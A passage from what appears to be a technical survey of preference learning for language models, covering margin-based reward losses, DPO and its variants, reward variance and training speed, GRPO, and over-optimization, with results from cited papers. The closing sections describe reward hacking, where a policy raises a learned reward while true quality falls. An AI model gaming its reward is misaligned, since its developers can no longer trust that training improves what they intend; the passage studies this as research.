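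The labels now set an upper limit on the gap as well as a lower one. Suppose the judge labels a response "slightly better" and the reward model gives a gap of 10. With a hand-set margin of 1, the loss is 0.0001, so training barely changes the gap. With the thresholds above, the loss is 9.0, so training will shrink it.

Learned thresholds have the same scale problem as the margins in earlier sections. If every gap already falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by 10 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent it.

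They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on each of two datasets with strength labels. The table shows the results averaged over those six combinations.

| Use of the strength label | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Hand-set weight on the whole loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Hand-set probability that the label is right | 73.8% | 59.9% |
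| Learned thresholds, same in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, separate for each direction | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Learned thresholds did best on average when they were the same in both directions. But this version beat the best of the three hand-set rules in only 7 of 12 comparisons, and the results varied widely between base models. With one dataset, for example, it led by 4 points on RewardBench using Llama but trailed by 4 points using Zephyr.

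These tests leave out the plain logistic loss. Afsharrad and colleagues compare it with the new method in one setting, where learned thresholds reduced the number of misordered pairs from 433 to 282. They also report that the average score gap in the misordered pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and conclude that the remaining errors are less severe. But the gap depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 8 would shrink its gaps by about as much without correcting the order of any pair, and the penalty on large thresholds tends to keep the new model's scores small.

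A better sign that the model learned about strength is that it predicted the judge's label to within one level, on a seven-level scale, for 72.5% of 448 test pairs. A reward model trained with hand-set margins did so for 48.7%, even with thresholds fitted to its scores. But precise labels didn't seem to matter much for ranking. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted some or all of the training labels by one level, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. All of these experiments evaluated reward models, and none tested whether a policy trained on the scores would write better answers.

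### DPO and its relatives

DPO also has a score gap, so a designer can add a margin to it. Its score comes from rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO puts the remaining difference into the logistic loss and adjusts the policy's probabilities directly.

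The three-answer example shows that this recovers the gaps between rewards. With true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, a uniform starting policy and β = 1, the best policy produces A 70.5% of the time, B 26.0% and C 3.5%. Dividing each probability by its starting value of one third and taking the logarithm gives 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. Each is 2.25 below the true reward, so the gaps are still 1 and 2.

Three related methods change the score, the loss or both: SLiC-HF (Yao Zhao and colleagues, 2023), IPO (Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, 2023) and SimPO (Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, 2024). In the table, g is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and length is counted in tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time.

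| Method | Score of answer y | Loss | Gap in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) | log(1 + e^(−g)) | 0.3 |
| SLiC-HF | log π(y) | max(0, δ − g) | −30 |
| IPO | log(π(y)/π₀(y)) | (g − 1/(2τ))² | 3 |
| SimPO | (β/length) · log π(y) | log(1 + e^(−(g − γ))) | 0.5 |

In the example, the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, up from −82 under the starting policy. The rejected answer has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50, down from −49. DPO uses β = 0.1 and SimPO uses β = 2.5.

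SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin δ, so a pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by δ. It doesn't compare the policy with its starting point, which saves computation but makes the score depend heavily on length. The preferred answer in the example has twice as many tokens, so it is far less probable, even though training has already raised its probability and lowered the rejected answer's. The full loss also includes a supervised term for imitating a reference answer, which keeps the policy from drifting too far.

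IPO addresses unanimous comparisons, on which the logistic loss never stops widening the gap. In DPO, the KL penalty that β represents then no longer holds the policy back, whatever the value of β. IPO instead aims for a fixed gap and penalizes overshooting as well as falling short. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the pair in the example still has 2 to go. A larger τ means a smaller target, and so a policy closer to its starting point. (Gaikwad's version, with a target of 1, measures the same gap in different units.)

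SimPO averages the log-probability over the tokens, so an answer doesn't score lower just because it is longer. It also drops the starting policy, so the score depends only on the probabilities the current policy gives the answer's tokens. The margin γ requires the preferred answer's score to exceed the other's by a set amount. With γ = 1, the pair in the example is in the right order, but the difference in scores is 0.5 less than the margin.

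### Comparing one preference with another

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn how strong a preference is without asking for a number. A judge sees two comparisons and says which preference is stronger. If answers A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, the judge should say that the preference for B over C is stronger than the preference for A over B, because the gaps are 2 and 1. If A were worth 10, the judge should say the opposite. Ordinary comparisons without errors would be the same in both cases.

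They add this information to DPO by using the weaker preference's current score gap as the margin for the stronger one. The loss for the stronger preference is

log(1 + e^(−(g_strong − g_weak))).

Training treats g_weak as a fixed number at each step, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the policy.

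The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored each answer. They used the scores to work out which preferences were stronger, then discarded the scores. In one version, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of two. In the other, they paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. The table gives ranking accuracy, the win rate against plain DPO as judged by a reward model, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers.

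| Training method | Ranking accuracy | Wins against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| DPO, fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| DPO, margins from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Preference comparisons, equal shares | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Preference comparisons, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The version with equal shares ranked answers far more accurately than any other, but its own answers were worse than those from the random version. Chittepu and colleagues found that its extra accuracy came from weak preferences, and that it did worse on strong ones. Ranking accuracy counts weak and strong preferences equally, although an error on a weak one usually matters less and some weak labels may be wrong.

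The random version did at least as well as the one with margins from the ratings, which is surprising because the ratings contain all the information in the preference comparisons and more. Units may explain part of this. A one-point lead in the ratings doesn't correspond to any particular gap in DPO's scores, so if it is used directly as a margin, the margin may be too large or too small. A margin taken from another gap in DPO's scores is already in the right units. The random version also gives strong preferences more weight, so the margin may not be the only reason it did well.

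A smaller, more realistic test used 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with GPT-4.1-mini judging which preferences were stronger. The random version beat plain DPO 65% of the time, and the version with margins from the scores beat it 58% of the time. The random version produced a better policy than plain DPO even though both ranked answers with 63% accuracy.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

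All four losses in the table above depend on the score gap, so a policy can lower its loss while becoming less likely to write the preferred answer. Suppose it initially writes each of two answers 2% of the time. After training, it writes the preferred one 1% of the time and the rejected one 0.1%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so DPO's loss has fallen. But their combined probability has dropped from 4% to 1.1%, and the other 2.9 percentage points have moved to answers that no judge compared.

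*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) traces this to what it calls *gradient entanglement*. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, where a reward model's score for an item fell after the item won a comparison, but with gradients in place of features. Let u be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, and v the same gradient for the rejected answer. After a small training step, the preferred answer becomes less likely if u · v is larger than u · u, and the rejected answer becomes more likely if u · v is larger than v · v. Both can't happen in the same step, because the step never narrows the gap between the two log-probabilities.

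The overlap u · v is large when the two answers are similar. If they differ only in whether they name Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia, lowering the probability of the wrong answer also lowers the probability of most of the words in the right one.

How much this matters depends on the pair. A policy that writes neither answer may be an improvement if both were poor, but if the preferred answer was ideal, training has made the policy less likely to write it. The other case is more worrying for safety, because the policy can become more likely to write a dangerous rejected answer while the gap continues to grow. SLiC-HF's supervised term offers some protection against a fall in the preferred answer's probability, because it directly raises the probability of a good answer, whatever happens to the gap.

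### Policies that misrank their training pairs

A policy can also lower DPO's loss on a pair while still giving the rejected answer a higher probability. Suppose the starting policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and training reduces this to 10 times. With β = 0.1, the score gap is 0.1 · log 100 = 0.46, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49. The pair therefore counts as correctly ordered if we measure accuracy with DPO's scores, but not if we use the policy's probabilities.

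Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the second kind of accuracy because a model's probabilities determine its answers. They tested four openly available models, two trained with DPO and two by reinforcement learning, on comparisons from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. On most common preference datasets, the models they tested scored below 60%.

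Length accounts for part of this. If every token has a probability of one half, a 200-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a 100-token answer, but people tend to prefer longer answers. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens raised accuracy to 53% or 54%, which is still close to chance.

The starting policy accounts for more. If a share α of judges prefers the first answer, perfect training with DPO or reinforcement learning gives

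π(first)/π(second) = π₀(first)/π₀(second) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

Suppose again that the first answer starts out 1,000 times less likely, and 70% of judges prefer it. With β = 0.1, the last factor is about 4,800, so the first answer ends up 4.8 times as likely as the second. With β = 1, the factor is only 2.3, so the order stays wrong even after perfect training.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect training could have achieved with the AlpacaFarm judges. With a moderate β, most of the models could have ranked well over 90% of pairs correctly. The KL penalty therefore explains only a small part of the low accuracy, and most comes from training that stops far short of the optimum. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting policy ranked wrongly, and they prove that even a mild initial error can make a correction nearly impossible. They conclude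 that policies trained this way fail to rank even their own training pairs well.

A low score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean the policy writes bad answers. It may never write either answer in a test pair, particularly if other models wrote them. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose with the win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from its starting point. Low ranking accuracy is better evidence against the common description of DPO as training a policy to assign higher probability to preferred answers than to rejected ones.

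### Uncertainty-normalized margins

Judges may find some prompts harder than others, for instance because the request is unclear. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) allows for this by giving each prompt a scale q, which is larger where judgements are noisier. It divides the reward gap between two answers by q, then applies the logistic function to get the probability that a judge prefers the higher-reward answer. With a gap of 2, that probability is 88% when q is 1 and 73% when q is 2.

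They consider two ways to combine this scale with a margin m that grows with the strength of the preference. In both cases, the result goes into the logistic loss in place of the plain score gap:

- g/q − m
- (g − m)/q

With a margin of 1 and a q of 2, the first formula requires a gap of 2 before the result is positive, and the second requires a gap of 1. In the second formula, q affects how sharply training responds when the gap falls short of the target but leaves the target itself unchanged.

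Comparisons alone can't determine q, because doubling the reward gaps and q together leaves every choice equally likely. Strength labels can help, since they provide margins in fixed units. Khorasani and colleagues prove when this is enough for a single prompt, and it always takes at least two comparisons. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of answers, so they train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt:

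1. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five temporary policies, each on four of the groups.
2. For each comparison, they calculate the score gap under the policy that didn't train on that prompt.
3. They fit the network to how far these gaps exceed or fall short of the margins, keeping q between 0.5 and 2.
4. They freeze the network and train the final policy.

The network tends to give a larger q to prompts where the temporary policies fell short. For a pair that misses its margin by 2, the second formula's push on the gap is 0.88 when q is 1 and 0.37 when q is 2, so the final policy learns less from pairs that the temporary policies got wrong. Li and colleagues do nearly the reverse by setting larger margins for pairs that the reward model can't yet separate. A pair may be hard because it involves a fine distinction worth learning or because its label is wrong, and neither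 paper's method can reliably separate the two cases. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that q may reflect a difficult task or errors in the temporary policies as well as uncertain judges.

Their strongest version uses the second formula and divides each answer's score by its length, as SimPO does. The table gives the win rate against plain DPO on 800 prompts, judged by a reward model, and a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1.

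| Training method | 1B model, against DPO | 8B model, against DPO | 8B model, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Strength margins only | 50.6% | 54.8% | – |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Strength margins and length correction | – | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| The same with a learned q | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

In the trained policies, margins based on strength made no clear difference to the smaller model and helped the larger one modestly. The learned scale made the largest difference. The 8B policy's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's on average, so length can't explain why the judges preferred them.

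Khorasani and colleagues trained each policy with only one random seed, so their confidence interval for the 8B result, 62.0% to 68.6%, covers the choice of prompts but not how much a second training run might differ. They also didn't retune every rival method. One of them, a DPO variant that adjusts β for each batch, beat plain DPO on only 8.7% of the 800 prompts and wrote answers more than twice as long, which suggests its settings were unsuitable. The new method also needs five extra training runs before the final one, and the comparison doesn't account for them. More seeds and an equal computing budget for the rival methods would show how much of the gain from 56.6% to 65.3% is due to the learned scale.

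## Reinforcement-learning experiments: when a correct ranking still trains slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still improve a policy so slowly that the developer stops training before much has changed. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and test it on language models.

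### Reward variance

The usual algorithms, called *policy gradient* methods, sample answers from the current policy, score them, and make the answers that beat the policy's average score more likely. In the simplest mathematical version, each answer has an adjustable number called a *logit*, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. A training step changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

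π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's average score on the prompt. If every answer that the policy is likely to write scores close to V, training hardly changes anything.

*Reward variance* is the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the current policy. It equals half the mean squared score gap. If r and r′ are the scores of two independent samples, then

E[(r − r′)²] = E[r²] + E[r′²] − 2 · E[r] · E[r′] = 2 · (E[r²] − E[r]²),

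and the last bracket is the variance. Ranking accuracy depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C a third of the time each. The reward variance is 1.56 for the true rewards (3, 2 and 0), 1.34 for model R (2.4, 2.5 and 0) and only 0.007 for model Q (3, 2.9 and 2.8). At the start of training, the average true reward rises 13 times as fast with R's scores as with Q's, even though R ranks B above A. The small gaps between Q's scores were already a disadvantage under a KL penalty, but here they slow training even without one. With unlimited time, training on Q's scores would still reach a higher true reward, because the policy would end up writing A rather than B, as it would with R's.

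### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues first prove a minimum training time for language-model policies in general. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. This applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time 10 times as long. A small gradient at the start wouldn't be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof rules that out by showing that low variance also limits how fast the gradient can change.

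The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The accurate model's scores all fall within a tiny range. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and can put all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it may order only 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training still works because the policy moves towards that good answer, at a speed that depends on how often the policy initially produced it.

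Razin and colleagues show that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. They don't conclude from this that accuracy is bad.

According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward only to a good short answer, and another only to an equally good long one. A policy that almost never writes long answers will improve quickly with the first and hardly at all with the second. The reverse holds for a policy that almost never writes short answers.

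The proofs simplify real training in two main ways. The second and third theorems assume that every answer has its own logit (a *tabular* policy), so learning about one answer has no effect on similar ones. All three theorems assume exact gradients, computed over every possible answer, but in practice developers estimate gradients from a few samples.

### A proxy that beat the true reward

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They relabelled the comparisons in UltraFeedback with its scores and trained five reward models on them. The five differed in how many of the training prompts had answers written by the policy itself instead of by other models. A sixth reward model was the true reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps all answers to a prompt in the right order. They normalized every reward to the same overall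 mean and spread, then used each one to train a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all from the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, all from other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
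| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For roughly the first of three passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. The accurate rewards also moved the policy less from its starting point for the same gain in true reward.

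Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after the first stage of training, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But six models is a very small sample, and the researchers built one of them to have low variance. When they repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41, while the correlation for the average was still 0.89.

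A second experiment used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and policies with about 1 to 3 billion. The table shows the gain in true reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | Tülu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
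| Llama 1B, Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3B, Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

For each of the three smaller policies, a different reward model came first, as we would expect from the third theorem. For the three larger ones, the reward model with the highest benchmark score always came first, though its lead on the last row is well within the variation between runs. With every policy, RM-Gemma had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers, so it produced the smallest true gain in four of the six rows.

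### Whether rescaling fixes the problem

If small gaps between scores slow training, a developer could multiply every score by 100. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, this has the same effect as taking steps 100 times as large. It would undo the squeezing of scores in the second theorem and speed up training with model Q. If we rescale Q and R to have the same variance, training with Q raises the true reward slightly faster than training with R from the start.

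Razin and colleagues object that real gradients contain noise, which rescaling amplifies too. In preliminary experiments, they found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results. This may be partly because they used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all the scores by the same number mostly just changes their size relative to the KL penalty. They also tried dividing each reward by its average spread *within* prompts. The correlation between the original variance and the true gain for the 1-billion-parameter policy dropped again, from 0.41 to 0.28. So scale probably accounts for some of the effect of variance, but these experiments can't show how much.

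Multiplying every reward by the same number can't fix gaps that are uneven across prompts. The shrunken true reward had normal gaps on half the prompts and gaps a thousand times smaller on the rest. The true reward had a milder version of this problem. After normalization its total variance was 1, but only 0.26 of that was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was variance between prompts, which doesn't help a policy choose what to write.

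Dividing by the spread separately for each prompt would have restored the shrunken scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, does this. It samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues tried GRPO only with the public reward models, so the shrunken-reward experiment mainly supports a claim about algorithms that don't normalize scores within each prompt.

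*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, argues that the link between variance and progress still holds in GRPO, with different constants. This is reasonable when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because the variance depends on how often the policy succeeds. But it is misleading when someone has only scaled down the scores, because the "constant" includes the spread of the scores, which GRPO divides by, so the scaling cancels out.

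Even GRPO leaves uneven gaps between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C at 3, 2.97 and 0. GRPO turns these scores into 0.59, 0.57 and −1.15, while the true rewards would become 0.87, 0.22 and −1.09. Training with the learned scores soon stops the policy from writing C but pushes it only weakly toward A over B. Once C is gone, groups contain only A and B, and GRPO scales the remaining gap of 0.03 up to the size a large gap would have. This is what the developer wants if the gap reflects quality, but if it comes from an irrelevant detail of wording, GRPO will reward that detail just as strongly.

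*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards by solving an optimization problem for each prompt, rather than multiplying them by a constant. The adjusted rewards have a higher variance under the starting policy and are then passed to GRPO. The paper claims a theoretical guarantee of faster training, based partly on Razin and colleagues' first theorem. But that theorem gives only a minimum training time, and raising the variance lowers this minimum without ensuring that training speeds up.

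### Errors that help

Reward variance measures how strongly the scores push the policy, but not in which direction. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which outputs gain probability and classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 29% of the time, and each of 70 bad answers 1% of the time. The true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the bad ones, so the average reward is −0.46 and both of the better answers are well above it. But the gradient on an answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.015 for the best answer and 0.365 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's probability grows so fast that the best answer initially becomes less likely. Once the policy writes almost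 nothing but the mediocre answer, the variance of the reward is close to zero and progress stalls.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The best answer is then the only one above average, so its probability rises from the start and the error helps training. The error also cuts the initial reward variance from 0.69 to 0.04, so choosing the reward with the higher variance would mean choosing the one under which training stalls.

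Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start, but the guaranteed *ratio* between the two training times grows slowly. Ignoring constants, making the best answer 10,000 times rarer only doubles that ratio. The proof also assumes that the answers share no features. If the mediocre answer does share features with the best one, learning to write the mediocre answer may help the policy reach the best one, and penalizing it could be a mistake.

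Their other categories follow from the same formula:

- An error is usually **benign** if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because training pushes the answer down anyway (unless it was the best answer). An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes is also benign, at least for a while.
- An error is **harmful** if a bad answer gets the top score. It can also be harmful if a common bad answer gets a middling score, since the policy may stall there.

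#### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use these categories to adjust ranking accuracy. In their *harm-aware accuracy*, a misranked pair isn't an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1, the rejected one scores 2 and the policy's average is 2.5. This pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will make both answers less likely.

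They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure better predicted the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But the rank correlation between harm-aware accuracy and the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

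The adjustment is uninformative when weak models wrote the test answers and a strong policy scores higher on average than every one of them, because every reward model then passes every pair. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore most useful when the test answers are about as good as those the policy already writes.

#### Partial credit

Training can also stall at mediocre answers when a program calculates the reward. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with two formatting rules. One reward gave half a point for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the policy initially followed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two rules were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to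 work.

In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward gives the policy nothing to learn from until it happens to get everything right, so partial credit may be the only way to start learning a hard task.

### Rebuilding the gaps from a ranking

If a reward model ranks answers well but spaces its scores badly, a developer can keep the ranking and replace the scores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for *generative reward models*, language models that write a judgement on which of two answers is better. Developers usually turn the judgement into a score by taking the probability the model gives to its verdict. Once the model has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability tends to be extreme whether the two answers are close or far apart in quality.

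Wang and colleagues want a reward that preserves the order of the answers and whose gaps reflect differences in quality. They construct it by counting wins in one of two ways:

- Each answer competes against the other answers that the policy has just written to the same prompt.
- Each answer competes against a fixed set of *anchor* answers from a reference policy. An answer that beats six of eight anchors gets six points.

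They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and compared these rewards with the judge's probabilities and with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
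| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes per pair | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Counting wins within a group adds no information about the size of the gaps in quality between answers. If the judgements don't contradict each other, eight answers get scores from 7 down to 0, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that this reward reflects relative quality. The reward's success suggests that evenly spaced scores can be good enough, provided the gaps between them are large enough to learn from and the order is mostly right.

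Anchors add a little more information. If all eight answers beat the same six anchors, they tie and the policy learns nothing from them, which is appropriate if they are equally good. Otherwise, the gap between two answers is the number of anchors ranked between them. As with best-of-N data, this gap measures how hard an answer is to beat but not how much better it is.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps. Each answer's reward is now based on several comparisons instead of one, so the order is probably more reliable too. Converting the ordinary reward model's scores into ranks would have been a useful control. Wang and colleagues recommend anchors for large groups, but anchors don't always reduce the number of judgements. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing the eight with each other takes at most 28. In their tests, 8 or 16 anchors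 gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results levelled off or got slightly worse.

### Over-optimization

So far, the learned ranking has been correct, or its errors have not made training fail. But a reward model learns to rank a particular set of answers, and training moves the policy towards different ones. *Over-optimization* begins when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward.

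*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has that feature, the learned scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. The reward model still correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers sampled from the starting policy, because the third answer is rarely sampled. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty as the penalty's weight β falls.

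| Price of moving, β | Share of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

By the last row, the reward model misranks nearly every pair of different answers that the policy produces. The error was benign in Shang and colleagues' sense only while the third answer was rare. Their guarantee for rare answers is limited in the same way, because the starting probability it allows for such an answer shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

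Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models, with a "gold" reward model standing in for the truth. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning follows

d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the formula continues to hold beyond the peak, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever a and b are.

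Best-of-N improved and over-optimized at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. In that experiment, the penalty therefore had no clear advantage over stopping early.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization can begin before the end of the first pass through the data.

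Aouad and colleagues prove that the greatest possible gain stops growing once the KL budget reaches about the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units.

Since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, its over-optimization must come from errors in that order, particularly near the top. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines the highest-scoring answers with a measure that stays the same under any order-preserving change to the scores. It considers separately whether the top of the ranking is unreliable and how large N must be before this does damage, and it uses held-out data to choose a limit on N. The audit needs answers whose true quality is known.

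Collecting more pairs of the original kind won't necessarily correct the reward model's errors on answers the policy produces during training. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of those answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself. Training with reward models that showed this pattern worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. A reward can also fail because it leaves out the quality that matters. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for using the right format. Training multiplied its reward by 4.7 but its accuracy by only 1.1.

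## Language-model experiments: improving on the models that supplied the data

A language model can improve by learning from pairs of answers that are both worse than those it already writes. In such experiments the trained model, or *student*, may beat either the source that wrote the answers or the judge that compared them. It is harder to show that the student beats the judge, because this requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the judge.

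In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train a policy on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the policy's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). The policy also beat much larger models that had only learned to imitate the references. This is an early example of a policy outperforming the people who wrote the reference summaries. The experiment can't show that the policy was better than the judges at telling good summaries from bad, because their preferences defined success.

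### Pairs of weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) deliberately used weak answers as the preferred ones. They propose that the quality gap between two answers, the "delta", can be enough to improve a student through DPO, even when imitating the better answer would make the student worse.

The first experiment used UltraFeedback without any answers from models that rank near or above Llama 3.2 3B in a public chatbot arena. In the second, the student, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the preferred answers itself, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. The training data therefore contained no answers better than those the student could already write. The table shows the student's average score on eight benchmarks.

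| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating the better answers in the weak pairs | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak pairs | 64.5 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

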